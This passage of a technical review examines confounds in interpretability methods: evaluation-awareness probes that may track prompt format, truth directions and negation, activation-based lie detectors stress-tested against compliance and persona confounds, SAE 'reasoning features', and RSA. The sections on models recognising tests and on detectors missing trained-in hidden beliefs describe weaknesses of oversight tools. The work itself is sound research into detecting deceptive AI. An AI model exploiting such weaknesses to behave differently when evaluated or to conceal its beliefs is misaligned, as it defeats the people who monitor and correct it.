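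- interaction: (98.5 − 7.2) − (100.0 − 0.0) = −8.7

When DeepSeek-V3 made the user requests formal and academic in tone but left them free-form, the standard probe classified almost none of them as evaluation, so a formal tone is not enough to trigger it. The probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation when some of them accidentally included an answer, and 94% to 95% after Devbunova removed the answers. The probe reads only the activations at the last token, so it may depend heavily on how a prompt ends.

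These percentages may understate the effect of context on the standard probe, because context can change a prompt's score without moving it across the threshold. An AUROC for separating benchmark questions from rewritten user requests would reveal such a difference in scores.

It is also debatable whether the standard probe was wrong about the two new groups. The opening line of a dialogue gives a model little evidence that it is being tested, even if the line comes from a test. A user's request with four lettered options looks like an exam question, and a person might reasonably take it for one. A model can infer a prompt's purpose only from cues like these, so layout can be evidence of a test as well as a confound, much as curvature can be evidence of an animal. Still, the experiment shows that a probe trained on the usual contrast cannot support the claim that a model distinguishes tests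 from real use by anything more than layout.

The result applies less directly to Nguyen and colleagues' yes-or-no direction, because its training pairs do not contrast benchmark questions with user requests, so it could not have learned the difference in layout from them. But they validated it largely on benchmarks and user queries, where format and context vary together, so its success there may reflect format rather than context. Testing it on Devbunova's four groups would show how much it depends on format.

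Later work still uses the usual contrast between real conversations and benchmarks. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studies six open-weight models using a large set of real conversations and two benchmarks, one on honesty and one on truthfulness.

### Could the retrained probe recognise the source?

Devbunova concludes that the probe trained on all four groups learns the underlying concept once format no longer predicts the label. But the source of the text still predicts it perfectly, because both deployment groups come from ShareGPT and neither evaluation group does. People ask chatbots about different things than examiners do, and the rewrites keep the users' topics. The probe could have learned these differences instead of anything about being tested.

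Length might also help the probe. Devbunova matched length only between the benchmark questions and the free-form user requests. Evaluation prompts tend to be shorter in both formats, because the dialogue lines are shorter than the requests and the benchmark questions are slightly shorter than the rewrites. The test set may also be easier than it seems. Each rewrite has the same content as an original request, so unless both went into the same split, the probe could have been trained on a request and tested on its rewrite.

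The probe classifies 100% of the dialogue lines as evaluation. If an opening line hardly reveals that it belongs to a test, the probe is probably recognising the kind of text. Devbunova's results at layer 8, the earliest layer examined, are nearly the same as at layer 24, which is also consistent with the probe using a fairly simple cue.

In Devbunova's test on safety benchmarks, both probes classified all 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as deployment, although these prompts come from evaluations. Probes that had learned to recognise evaluation in general should have flagged at least some of them. The prompts don't come from ShareGPT either, so the probes have not learned to call everything outside ShareGPT an evaluation. They may have learned whether the content resembles what people ask chatbots for, which would fit all of these results. Or the model may treat harmful requests as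 coming from real users, in which case the probes would be reading the model correctly.

The design lacks evaluation prompts made from ShareGPT requests. A researcher could take requests not used to train the probe and add a line indicating that an examiner will grade the answer. For comparison, she would add a line of similar length to the same requests, indicating that a user is waiting for the answer. A probe that detects the source would classify both versions as deployment, while one that detects evaluation would separate them. The added lines would need many different wordings, or the probe might respond to a phrase such as "grade the answer". Including exam questions that real students have pasted into a chatbot for help would supply the opposite combination and fully cross source with context.

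### Truth, likelihood and the word "not"

Researchers who look for truth in activations have dealt with confounds for longer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), by Burns and colleagues, introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth direction without using any labels. It turns each question into a pair of texts, one with the answer "Yes" and one with the answer "No". A probe gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimises the average over all pairs of:

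(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1. The right-hand term penalises a probe that gives 0.5 to everything.

A probe could satisfy both terms by detecting the word "Yes". To prevent this, the method subtracts the average representation of all "Yes" texts from the representation of each one, and does the same for the "No" texts. This removes the main effect of the answer word. The word is crossed with truth in these pairs, since "Yes" is right for some questions and wrong for others. But *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the strongest remaining pattern may not be knowledge. If the prompts mention someone's opinion, for example, agreement with that opinion also flips between the two answers.

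*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested both this method and supervised probes, and found that both failed to generalise in basic ways. The supervised probes were small neural networks trained on LLaMA 30B's activations for true and false statements about animals, cities, chemical elements and other topics. At layer 56 of 60, they correctly classified 82.1% of scientific statements without having trained on that topic. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", for example. Accuracy fell to 37.3% for scientific statements, and from 76.6% to 46.0% for statements about companies.

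A probe that ignored "not" would give each negated statement the same answer as the original, so it would be right about as often as it had been wrong before, or roughly 18% of the time for the scientific statements. The actual accuracy of 37.3% lies between this and the 50% expected from guessing, so the probe's answers partly carried over from the original statements. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, but accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to 56.8%.

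Negation also helps separate truth from likelihood. A language model learns to predict text, so its activations hold information about how probable a text is, and true statements are usually more probable than false ones. "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true, but few people would write it. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), by Marks and Tegmark, tested whether a direction follows truth or likelihood, using data sets that separate the two. They concluded that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple statements linearly. Later studies have reused their statements about cities and Spanish–English translations, and the negated versions of both.

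### A general truth direction and one that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, crossed truth with negation and found two directions. One separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain a negation. The other also separates them, but points the opposite way for negated statements. In the version of their model that *Social Priors* (2026) uses, with the general truth term written out, a statement's activations are approximately:

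a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average for statements of the same topic and form. τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is the one that flips. For one topic, the four means are:

| | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| True | μ_A + t_G + t_P | μ_N + t_G − t_P |
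| False | μ_A − t_G − t_P | μ_N − t_G + t_P |

In factorial terms, t_G reflects the main effect of truth, and t_P reflects the interaction between truth and negation. The difference between μ_A and μ_N is the main effect of negation.

The table also shows why probes trained only on affirmative statements fail. Subtracting the false mean from the true mean in the left-hand column gives 2(t_G + t_P), so the probe's direction is a mixture of the two. In the right-hand column, the same difference is 2(t_G − t_P). Projecting it onto the probe's direction, t_G + t_P, gives:

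2(t_G − t_P) · (t_G + t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe still scores true negated statements higher on average than false ones. If the two vectors have the same length, the averages are equal and the probe does not help distinguish true from false. If t_P is longer, the probe systematically classifies true negated statements as false. A researcher who also has negated statements can separate the vectors by finding one truth direction for affirmative statements and another for negated statements. The sum of these directions is proportional to t_G, and their difference is proportional to t_P.

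For a single topic, this model fits any four means exactly because it has four free vectors: μ_A, μ_N, t_G and t_P. It becomes a testable claim about language models only when the same t_G and t_P must fit several topics. With six topics, for instance, 14 vectors must fit 24 means. Success on new topics is therefore the main evidence for a general truth direction.

That evidence is fairly strong for simple statements. *Social Priors* fitted t_G in Qwen3 32B to four sets of 354 statements, which covered cities and translations in affirmative and negated form. t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 1.0 in both forms. On 200 other statements, its AUROC ranged from 0.94 to 1.00 across 15 models, with a median of 0.96. But at a threshold that mislabelled 1% of the negative cases, it typically identified only half of the positive ones. Bürger and colleagues also tested a linear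 classifier on 52 scenarios in which the language model itself produces lies, and the classifier was right 93.8% of the time.

### Which layers and models have a general direction?

The relative lengths of t_G and t_P vary between layers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of this kind. On the negated versions, the probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, which means they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers did well on the negated versions too.

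Poulis and colleagues also measured the share of truth-related variation along each direction. At layer 7, it was about 0.38 for t_P and 0.1 for t_G. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, it was about 0.33 for both, and by the middle of the network t_G had the larger share. These results are close to what the formula predicts, because the variation along a direction grows with the square of its length.

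The product τp is +1 for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 when "Australia" replaces "France". On these statements, t_P therefore tracks whether the city and the country belong together. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the early probes mainly capture "sentence polarity", meaning whether a statement is affirmative or negated, but polarity alone would not separate true affirmative statements from false ones. The early layers may represent the match between city and country, and later layers may combine it with "not" to compute whether the statement is true.

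Whether a probe generalises to negated statements also depends on the language model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes generalised on none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, four in Llama 3.1 8B, five in Llama 3.1 70B and all six in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. Bao and colleagues infer that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that the inconsistency Levinstein and Herrmann found lay in the language model rather than the probe. Their criterion was lenient, as they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success. Still, the trend helps to explain why LLaMA 30B, an older model, did so poorly even in its late layers.

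Bao and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 8B random weights and trained four kinds of probe on it. Their AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 with the trained weights. The probes therefore depended on something the model had learned, unlike the simulated probes of Kutluozen and colleagues, which did as well on a random network.

A truth direction that survives negation may still fail on other kinds of truth. Poulis and colleagues found that truth became readable later in the network when the model had to do arithmetic or count cities in a list. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on factual truth fail to detect sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and that probes trained on sycophancy fail to detect factual truth. Training on every domain at once still produced a direction that worked across all of them. That direction may reflect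 one shared representation, or the linear probe may have added up several narrower ones. Context can also change the truth direction for a single statement. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma compared truth vectors with and without added context and found that the two were roughly at right angles in early layers.

### Truth or compliance

Developers train language models to give true answers, so a true answer is usually also likely and in line with instructions. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, whose team includes Bürger, built three test sets that reverse these links:

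- Likelihood: the prompt contains examples with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so the model is more likely to give a false answer than a true one.
- Persona belief: the model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to say so.
- Compliance: the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the false answer, "[11]", follows it.

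Von Klinski and colleagues also had models play 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In the simpler version of the test, true answers follow an ordinary assistant prompt and false ones follow a character prompt, so a probe can score well by detecting which prompt was used. In the stricter version, both answers follow the same character prompt. An answer counts as true if it agrees with what the model says as an ordinary assistant, and they kept only questions that the model answered correctly in that role.

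The table gives the AUROC in Llama 3.3 70B for four of the probes.

| What the probe learned from | Characters, different prompts | Characters, same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, affirmative and negated | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
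| Statements plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The top row shows a version of the probes from the work of Marks, Tegmark and Bürger, adapted to chat. Crossing truth with negation seems to have protected it from confounding by likelihood but not by compliance. One possible explanation is that, in its training data, the user asks the model to state a fact, so a false statement also disobeys the request. This cannot fully explain the result, because the original version was trained on statements without any request and still scored only 0.070 on compliance.

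A low AUROC on the compliance test shows that compliance affects the probe's scores more than truth does, but the probe may still respond to truth even if the AUROC is near 0. The test compares the true, noncompliant answer "(13)" with the false, compliant answer "[11]", and leaves out the true answer "[13]" and the false answer "(11)". If the two effects add up, the difference between the scores of "(13)" and "[11]" equals the effect of truth minus the effect of compliance. With all four answers, a researcher could measure both effects and their interaction.

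The bottom row shows results for a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues. They added yes-or-no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer to its training data, so that true answers would be unlikely and disobey the prompt. The perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are therefore unsurprising. The score of 0.976 on characters with the same prompt is better evidence, because the probe had not been trained on any of these characters. Across three models, it never scored below 0.900 on either version of the character test. However, a character prompt resembles an instruction to answer wrongly, so the test is somewhat similar to the training data.

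Confounds other than likelihood, persona belief and compliance probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three confound tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 on characters with the same prompt.

Lies that a model is trained to tell appear to be harder to detect than lies that it is prompted to tell. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, evaluated lie detectors on both. On 31 open-weight models prompted to lie, detectors based on activations worked better on more capable models. They did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, though the "Did you lie?" probe kept more of its accuracy than the others. One possible reason is that a detector can do well on prompted lies by picking up traces of the prompt that encouraged them. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

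## Features found in uncontrolled text and tested afterwards

A researcher who builds matched or crossed texts has to choose the concept first, but much interpretability research works in the opposite order. The researcher ranks passages of ordinary text by how strongly a neuron or SAE feature responds to them, then names the neuron or feature after what the highest-ranked passages have in common. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, for example, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) recorded each feature's activation on 200,000 samples and kept the top 100. These texts are uncontrolled, so the name is only a hypothesis, and any test of it has to come afterwards.

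### One neuron with several meanings

The examples that most activate a neuron can be very misleading, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They studied neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 was most active on those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it was most active on historical events introduced by a date. In novels, it was most active when someone took an object out of a pocket or briefcase. A researcher who saw only one of these lists could have named the neuron with some confidence and missed the other two patterns.

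Bolukbasi and colleagues then had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them which were top tens and which were random draws. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top tens for randomly chosen neurons, compared with 14% of the random draws, so the patterns were real. But top tens for random directions contained a pattern just as often (82%). Across four collections of text, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

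The main cause seems to be geometric. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so sentences form clusters, and each collection occupies its own region of activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction often come from one cluster, so they share a theme. In another collection, the furthest sentences come from a cluster with a different theme.

Some directions kept a meaning across collections. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's activation in all four collections. This is far more than chance would produce, but far less than the 23% to 30% found within any single collection.

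Bolukbasi and colleagues advise researchers to test an interpretation on several datasets. A single varied dataset also helps. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) drew its top examples from the Pile, which combines many smaller datasets, and found that each neuron's examples came from at least two of them. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text.

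### Do "reasoning features" respond to reasoning?

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. This written reasoning contains many words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively". Several research groups have looked for SAE features that are more active on such text than on other text, and called them reasoning features. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether these features respond to the reasoning or to the words that often accompany it.

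They first selected candidates in the usual way. They took 1,000 passages of 64 tokens from a collection of reasoning text and 1,000 from the Pile, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between two means in units of standard deviation:

d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / pooled standard deviation

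Ma and colleagues took the 100 features with the highest d as candidates. They repeated this for several models and layers and for two reasoning collections, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions. The candidates' average d ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, conventionally a medium to large effect.

This contrast is loosely controlled even by the standards of the field, because worked mathematics differs from web text in subject as well as in reasoning. Comparing worked answers with direct answers to the same questions would keep the subject constant. The candidate features also depended heavily on the collection used. In the Gemma 3 models, the two reasoning collections shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 features at any layer.

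Ma and colleagues then found the tokens on which each candidate was most active and inserted three of them into 64-token passages from the Pile, at the start, at random positions or in place of other words. They also inserted two- and three-token sequences, and tokens with their usual context. They calculated d again between 500 passages with insertions and 500 without, and classified each candidate by the insertion method with the largest effect. The shares in the table combine the 14 main configurations of model, layer and reasoning collection, with 100 candidates each.

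| Class | Effect of the insertion | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | d of 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | d from 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | d from 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | d below 0.2, or not significant | 26% |

Between 45% and 90% of the candidates in each configuration responded at least weakly. The range widens to 43% to 96% with eight more configurations that used other models or other ways of ranking the features. These results can hardly be explained by choosing the best of several methods, although that does favour large effects. With 500 passages per condition, the standard error of d is about 0.06, so noise alone would rarely produce a d of 0.2.

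How much the inserted words explain is less clear. For Gemma 3 12B at layer 22 with the mathematics collection, the average activation rose from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text, but a few very active features dominate that average. The median rose only from 26 to 69, against 144 on reasoning text, so the words probably account for about a third of the difference for a typical feature. This configuration had the most context-dependent features of the 14, and the words may explain more in the others. In the two older Gemma 2 models, however, at most 8% of the candidates were fully token-driven.

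### Counterexamples written by a language model

For the context-dependent candidates, Ma and colleagues gave another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, the passages and tokens that most activated each feature and had it propose what the feature might be detecting. Gemini then wrote two kinds of text to separate that pattern from reasoning. False positives were texts without reasoning that activated the feature to more than half its maximum on reasoning text. False negatives were paraphrases of the original passages that kept the reasoning but brought the activation below 5% of that maximum. Gemini made five attempts at each kind of text per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped once it had three successes of each kind.

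Ma and colleagues tested 248 features from the main configurations in this way, and Gemini classified none of them as a genuine reasoning feature. Some of the counterexamples are convincing. One feature was active on the opening "First, I need to", even in a text where the narrator needed to catch their breath after running from the subway. Another was active on words such as "separately" and "individually", including in a text about packing china. A third was active on a first-person plan to divide four bananas between two friends, but not on an impersonal paraphrase.

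Other counterexamples depend on what counts as reasoning. One of Gemini's texts "without reasoning" describes someone assembling a bookshelf and working out which board goes at the bottom. This is a plan, so a feature for planning should respond to it. Some paraphrases also lose the reasoning they were meant to keep. In one original passage, the writer decides which aspects of AI ethics to consider and in what order, but the paraphrase only states that ethical risks are greatest during data collection.

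Ma and colleagues also did not include a positive control. Gemini could make up to 50 attempts at each kind of text, and almost any imperfect detector will fail on a few texts written to defeat it. If they had run the same procedure on features with a well-established meaning, and most had survived, the score of 0 out of 248 would be much stronger evidence. Without that control, the individual counterexamples are more informative than the total.

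The definition is also strict, since a genuine reasoning feature must respond reliably to reasoning, not respond to the typical phrases without it, and stay active when the wording changes. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes features that respond partly to a phrase and partly to reasoning. It also excludes information spread over many features. A linear probe can add up weak evidence from hundreds of features, none of which would pass the test alone. To test groups of features, researchers have to manipulate several at once. Chen, Plaat and van Stein do this in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* by moving a small set of features from a run with written-out reasoning into a run without it. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which cites Ma and colleagues, instead proposes SAEs that work on chunks of text. A feature of a whole chunk is less tied to any one word, though it could still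 reflect the chunk's style.

Ma and colleagues also added three of the candidate features to the activations of Gemma 3 12B while it solved problems. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6% with one feature and 20.2% with another, although they describe "minimal changes" in their abstract. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so adding these features probably disrupted the model's answers in general. The result is therefore weak evidence about what the features represent.

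### Why an SAE might keep the cue and lose the rest

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect features for cue words. They model the activations on reasoning text as:

h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue such as "wait", which is always present with the same strength a. The random vector g represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as the phrasing and the choice of steps. It is spread evenly over k − 1 other directions and has an average squared length of 1. All k directions are at right angles to each other.

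Suppose an SAE already has exactly these directions in its dictionary W. It then chooses the coefficients z that minimise:

‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The solution moves every coefficient towards zero by λ/2, which is a small fraction of a large coefficient, and sets any coefficient smaller than λ/2 in absolute value to exactly zero.

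The theorem limits how much of the varying part survives. If E is the expected sum of its squared coefficients, then:

E ≤ b² × √(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

For example, when the cue and the varying part are equally strong (a = b = 1), λ = 0.4 and there are 100 varying directions, each varying coefficient is typically about 0.1, below the cut-off of 0.2. Then u = 0.4 × 10 / 2 = 2, and the bound is 0.80 × 0.135 / 2 = 0.054, so at most 5.4% of the varying part's squared length remains. The exact formula in the proof gives 1.2%. The cue's coefficient falls only from 1 to 0.8, which leaves 64% of its squared length. If the varying part were spread over 4 directions instead of 100, about half of its squared length would remain.

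The result depends on how strong and how stable each component is, and Ma and colleagues assume that the stable component is a word and the varying one is the reasoning. If the network had an internal state that accompanied every change of approach, whatever the wording, that state would also be stable, and the SAE would keep it for the same reason. Real SAEs also learn their directions from data and have many more of them than the activations have dimensions, so some of their features could represent common patterns in the variation. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, and it serves that purpose well because it shows how an SAE could represent the cue instead of the reasoning. Experiments are still needed to find out whether SAEs do this.

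### The case for reasoning features

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, make the most detailed case that such features exist. They studied a version of Llama 8B trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They chose 10 words that mark reasoning by comparing DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning with reference solutions to the same problems, which kept the subject constant. They then scored each SAE feature by how much of its activity fell within a few tokens of these words, favouring features that responded to many of the words over those that responded to one or two.

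The researchers took the top 200 of 65,536 features and read the passages that activated them. They kept 46 that seemed to correspond to uncertainty, exploration of alternatives, or reflection on earlier steps. Selecting features by words makes them likely to be related to those words, so the case that they correspond to these processes depends on two further experiments.

Galichin and colleagues amplified individual features while the model solved problems. Amplifying the most successful feature raised the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 53.3% to 66.7%, which is four more problems out of 30. Of the ten features they examined closely, seven improved results on all three benchmarks and usually lengthened the model's written reasoning. However, they had picked nine of the ten for their results on one of these benchmarks, so the gains on that benchmark are probably too high.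 Ma and colleagues object more broadly that a feature for the word "wait" could have the same effect, because amplifying it would make the model write "wait" more often, then continue for longer and check more of its work.

In the other experiment, Galichin and colleagues trained an SAE on ordinary Llama 8B with ordinary text, then continued its training after switching to the reasoning model, to reasoning text, or to both. The table shows how many of the 46 features had a close match in each resulting SAE.

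| | Ordinary text | Reasoning text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0% | 4% |
| Reasoning model | 0% | 51–60% |

This is better evidence than the steering. If the features only responded to reading the word "wait", the ordinary model should also have them when it reads the same text. But the 46 features came from an SAE trained on the reasoning model, partly with reasoning text, so the bottom right-hand cell should have the closest matches whatever the features represent. Calculating the same percentages for features unrelated to reasoning would show how much of the pattern comes from the SAE's training. The reasoning model also writes "wait" far more often than the ordinary one, so it may have developed features for producing the word.

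Ma and colleagues ran their tests on this model with the SAE from Galichin and colleagues. Inserted words activated 77% of the candidates from the mathematics collection and 59% of those from the general one, and none of the 40 context-dependent features they examined passed. But they ranked the features by Cohen's d, so the results do not show how many of the 46 would fail. Galichin and colleagues first released their work in 2025 and do not respond to these tests.

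### Is "wait" part of the reasoning?

The insertion test treats a word such as "wait" as a confound. But if writing "wait" helps a model reconsider, a feature for the word might contribute to the model's reasoning. Researchers have tested this by preventing models from writing such words, and the results conflict.

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, found that a model's activations suddenly carry much more information about the correct answer at a few points in its working. The words at these points are often "wait", "hmm", "so" or "therefore". Blocking these words significantly reduced accuracy, while blocking the same number of random tokens had little effect.

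Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, blocked 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "but" and "maybe". The reasoning model QwQ-32B then wrote 16% to 31% less on three mathematics competitions. Its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 71.3% on one and rose slightly on the other two. The models could still reconsider earlier steps without these words. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) penalised a similar list of words and also found almost no loss of accuracy on a mathematics benchmark.

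The choice of words may explain part of the disagreement, because the list of 17 omits "so" and "therefore". Those words introduce conclusions, so removing them may impair a model's reasoning more than removing "wait" does. It is also unclear whether "wait" marks successful reasoning. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability that a version of DeepSeek-R1 assigned to the word at the start of a new paragraph. The average was 25.8% in reasoning that led to a wrong answer and 15.4% in reasoning that led to a right one. Problem difficulty could produce this difference, since a model has more to reconsider on harder problems.

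If a model can reason almost as well without "wait", detecting the word is not the same as detecting the reasoning, even if the word sometimes helps. Inserting the word into a text does not test for a different kind of feature, one that leads the model to write "wait" at the right moment. Troitskii and colleagues looked for such features at the token just before "wait". They selected the 50 features that most increased the word's probability and the 50 that most decreased it.

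Amplifying many of the features in the first group did little more than make the model write "wait" over and over. Some in the second group changed how the model continued, for example by making it return to the start of the problem or express uncertainty. Troitskii and colleagues explored these effects on a single problem about prime numbers, then tested four features on 100 mathematics problems. Accuracy stayed near the original 81% for three features and fell to 61% for the fourth. The study therefore offers some evidence that features can influence how the model works through a problem, but no evidence that they improve its reasoning.

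### Testing afterwards or matching in advance

In natural text, cue words and reasoning usually occur together. Gemini's false positives contain the cue without the reasoning, and its false negatives contain the reasoning without the cue. Adding ordinary reasoning text and ordinary text without reasoning completes a two-by-two factorial design for each feature. But the procedure selects texts that produce the desired result, so main effects calculated only from the successful texts would exaggerate the cue's role. Including Gemini's failed attempts would give a fairer estimate and show how often a feature responds wrongly. A matched set provides that rate from the start, because the researcher chooses the texts before seeing the activations.

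Testing afterwards has the advantage of starting from what activates the feature. One feature that Ma and colleagues examined was active on "the" and "its" in sentences that set out the steps of a task. Someone preparing matched texts in advance might have balanced "wait", "therefore" and passage length, but would probably not have thought to balance "the".

However, testing afterwards covers only the features picked in the selection step. Ma and colleagues tested 100 of the 16,384 features in each Gemma SAE. Suppose a feature that really tracks reasoning has a d of 0.5, and 100 features for cue words and mathematical vocabulary have a higher d. The reasoning feature would then never be tested. If the researcher had matched the texts for cue words and subject in advance, those 100 features would have had a d close to 0, and the reasoning feature would have ranked higher.

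Researchers could combine the two approaches by using counterexamples to select features as well as to reject them. They could take a large set of texts like Gemini's and rank all 16,384 features again, comparing reasoning without cue words to cue words without reasoning. Features that respond to cue words would have a negative d, and features that respond to reasoning would have a positive one. Since one language model would have written both sets, its style would be less likely to distinguish them. Ma and colleagues do not report such a ranking, so their results provide much more evidence about the features that the usual contrast selects than about the thousands it leaves out.

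## Representational similarity analysis and its confounds

Probes and SAE features deal with one property at a time, while representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two whole systems, such as a brain region and a layer of a network. It measures whether pairs of stimuli that produce similar responses in one system also do so in the other. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced RSA to neuroscience in 2008. It can compare a monkey's brain with a network, even though no neuron corresponds to a particular unit of the network, because both systems can respond to the same pictures.

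### From activations to a single score

Suppose two systems respond to pictures of a sheep, a pig, a ruler and a table knife. System A has two units and system B has three, with these activations:

| Stimulus | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 3, 0 | 2, 0, 1 |
| Pig | 3, 1 | 2, 1, 1 |
| Ruler | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 3 |
| Knife | 0, 2 | 0, 1, 3 |

To measure how differently a system responds to two stimuli, the researcher subtracts one set of activations from the other, squares the differences and adds them up. For the sheep and the knife in system A, this gives (3 − 0)² + (0 − 2)² = 13. The distances between all pairs form the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) of system A:

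| | Sheep | Pig | Ruler | Knife |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 0 | 1 | 10 | 13 |
| Pig | 1 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Ruler | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Knife | 13 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

The two halves of the RDM mirror each other, so it contains six different comparisons. Row by row, the distances are 1, 10, 13, 9, 10 and 1. The same calculation for system B gives 1, 8, 9, 9, 8 and 1. The RSA score is the correlation between the two lists, 0.97. Researchers also use other distances, such as 1 minus the correlation between two activation patterns, and often correlate the ranks of the distances instead of their values.

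*Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics* (2016) compared an object-recognition network with human brains on 118 photographs, so each RDM covers 6,903 pairs. It computed one RDM for each layer of the network, each location in the fMRI data, and each millisecond of magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Correlating the network's RDMs with the brain's showed where and when the brain's pattern of similarities resembled the network's.

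An RDM leaves out what each unit does. In *How can deep learning advance computational modeling of sensory information processing?*, Thompson, Bengio and colleagues (2018) point out that rotating or shifting all the activations leaves every distance unchanged, so infinitely many codes have the same RDM. They compare this to the numerals 37 and XXXVII, which identify the same number in different forms. A high RSA score therefore shows that two systems separate the stimuli to similar degrees, but gives very little information about the form of either code.

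Machine learning researchers often use a close relative, centered kernel alignment (CKA). They subtract each unit's average activation, then calculate a similarity for every pair of stimuli by multiplying their activations unit by unit and adding up the products. If K and L are the resulting similarity matrices of the two systems, then:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The sums run over all pairs of stimuli i and j, including each stimulus paired with itself. CKA is 1 if the matrices are proportional, and 0.99 for systems A and B.

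CKA can be far too high when there are many more units than stimuli, as is common in brain recordings. Random activations for different stimuli are then nearly orthogonal, so the two systems' similarity matrices both have large values on the diagonal and values close to 0 elsewhere. The matrices therefore look alike even if the systems have nothing in common. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends a debiased version of CKA for this reason.

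### Two properties that vary together

Systems A and B respond to different properties. The left-hand unit of A is active for animals, whereas the outer units of B distinguish round things from long ones. Their RDMs match because the two animals are round and the two tools are long.

A crossed set exposes this. Suppose a snake and a wheel replace the pig and the knife. System A responds to them with (3, 1) and (0, 2), and system B with (0, 1, 3) and (2, 1, 1). The correlation between the RDMs falls from 0.97 to −0.65, and CKA falls from 0.99 to 0.01. (The correlation is negative because, with one stimulus per combination, two stimuli of the same category never have the same shape. With ten per combination, two systems that responded only to category and only to shape would have a correlation of about −0.03.)

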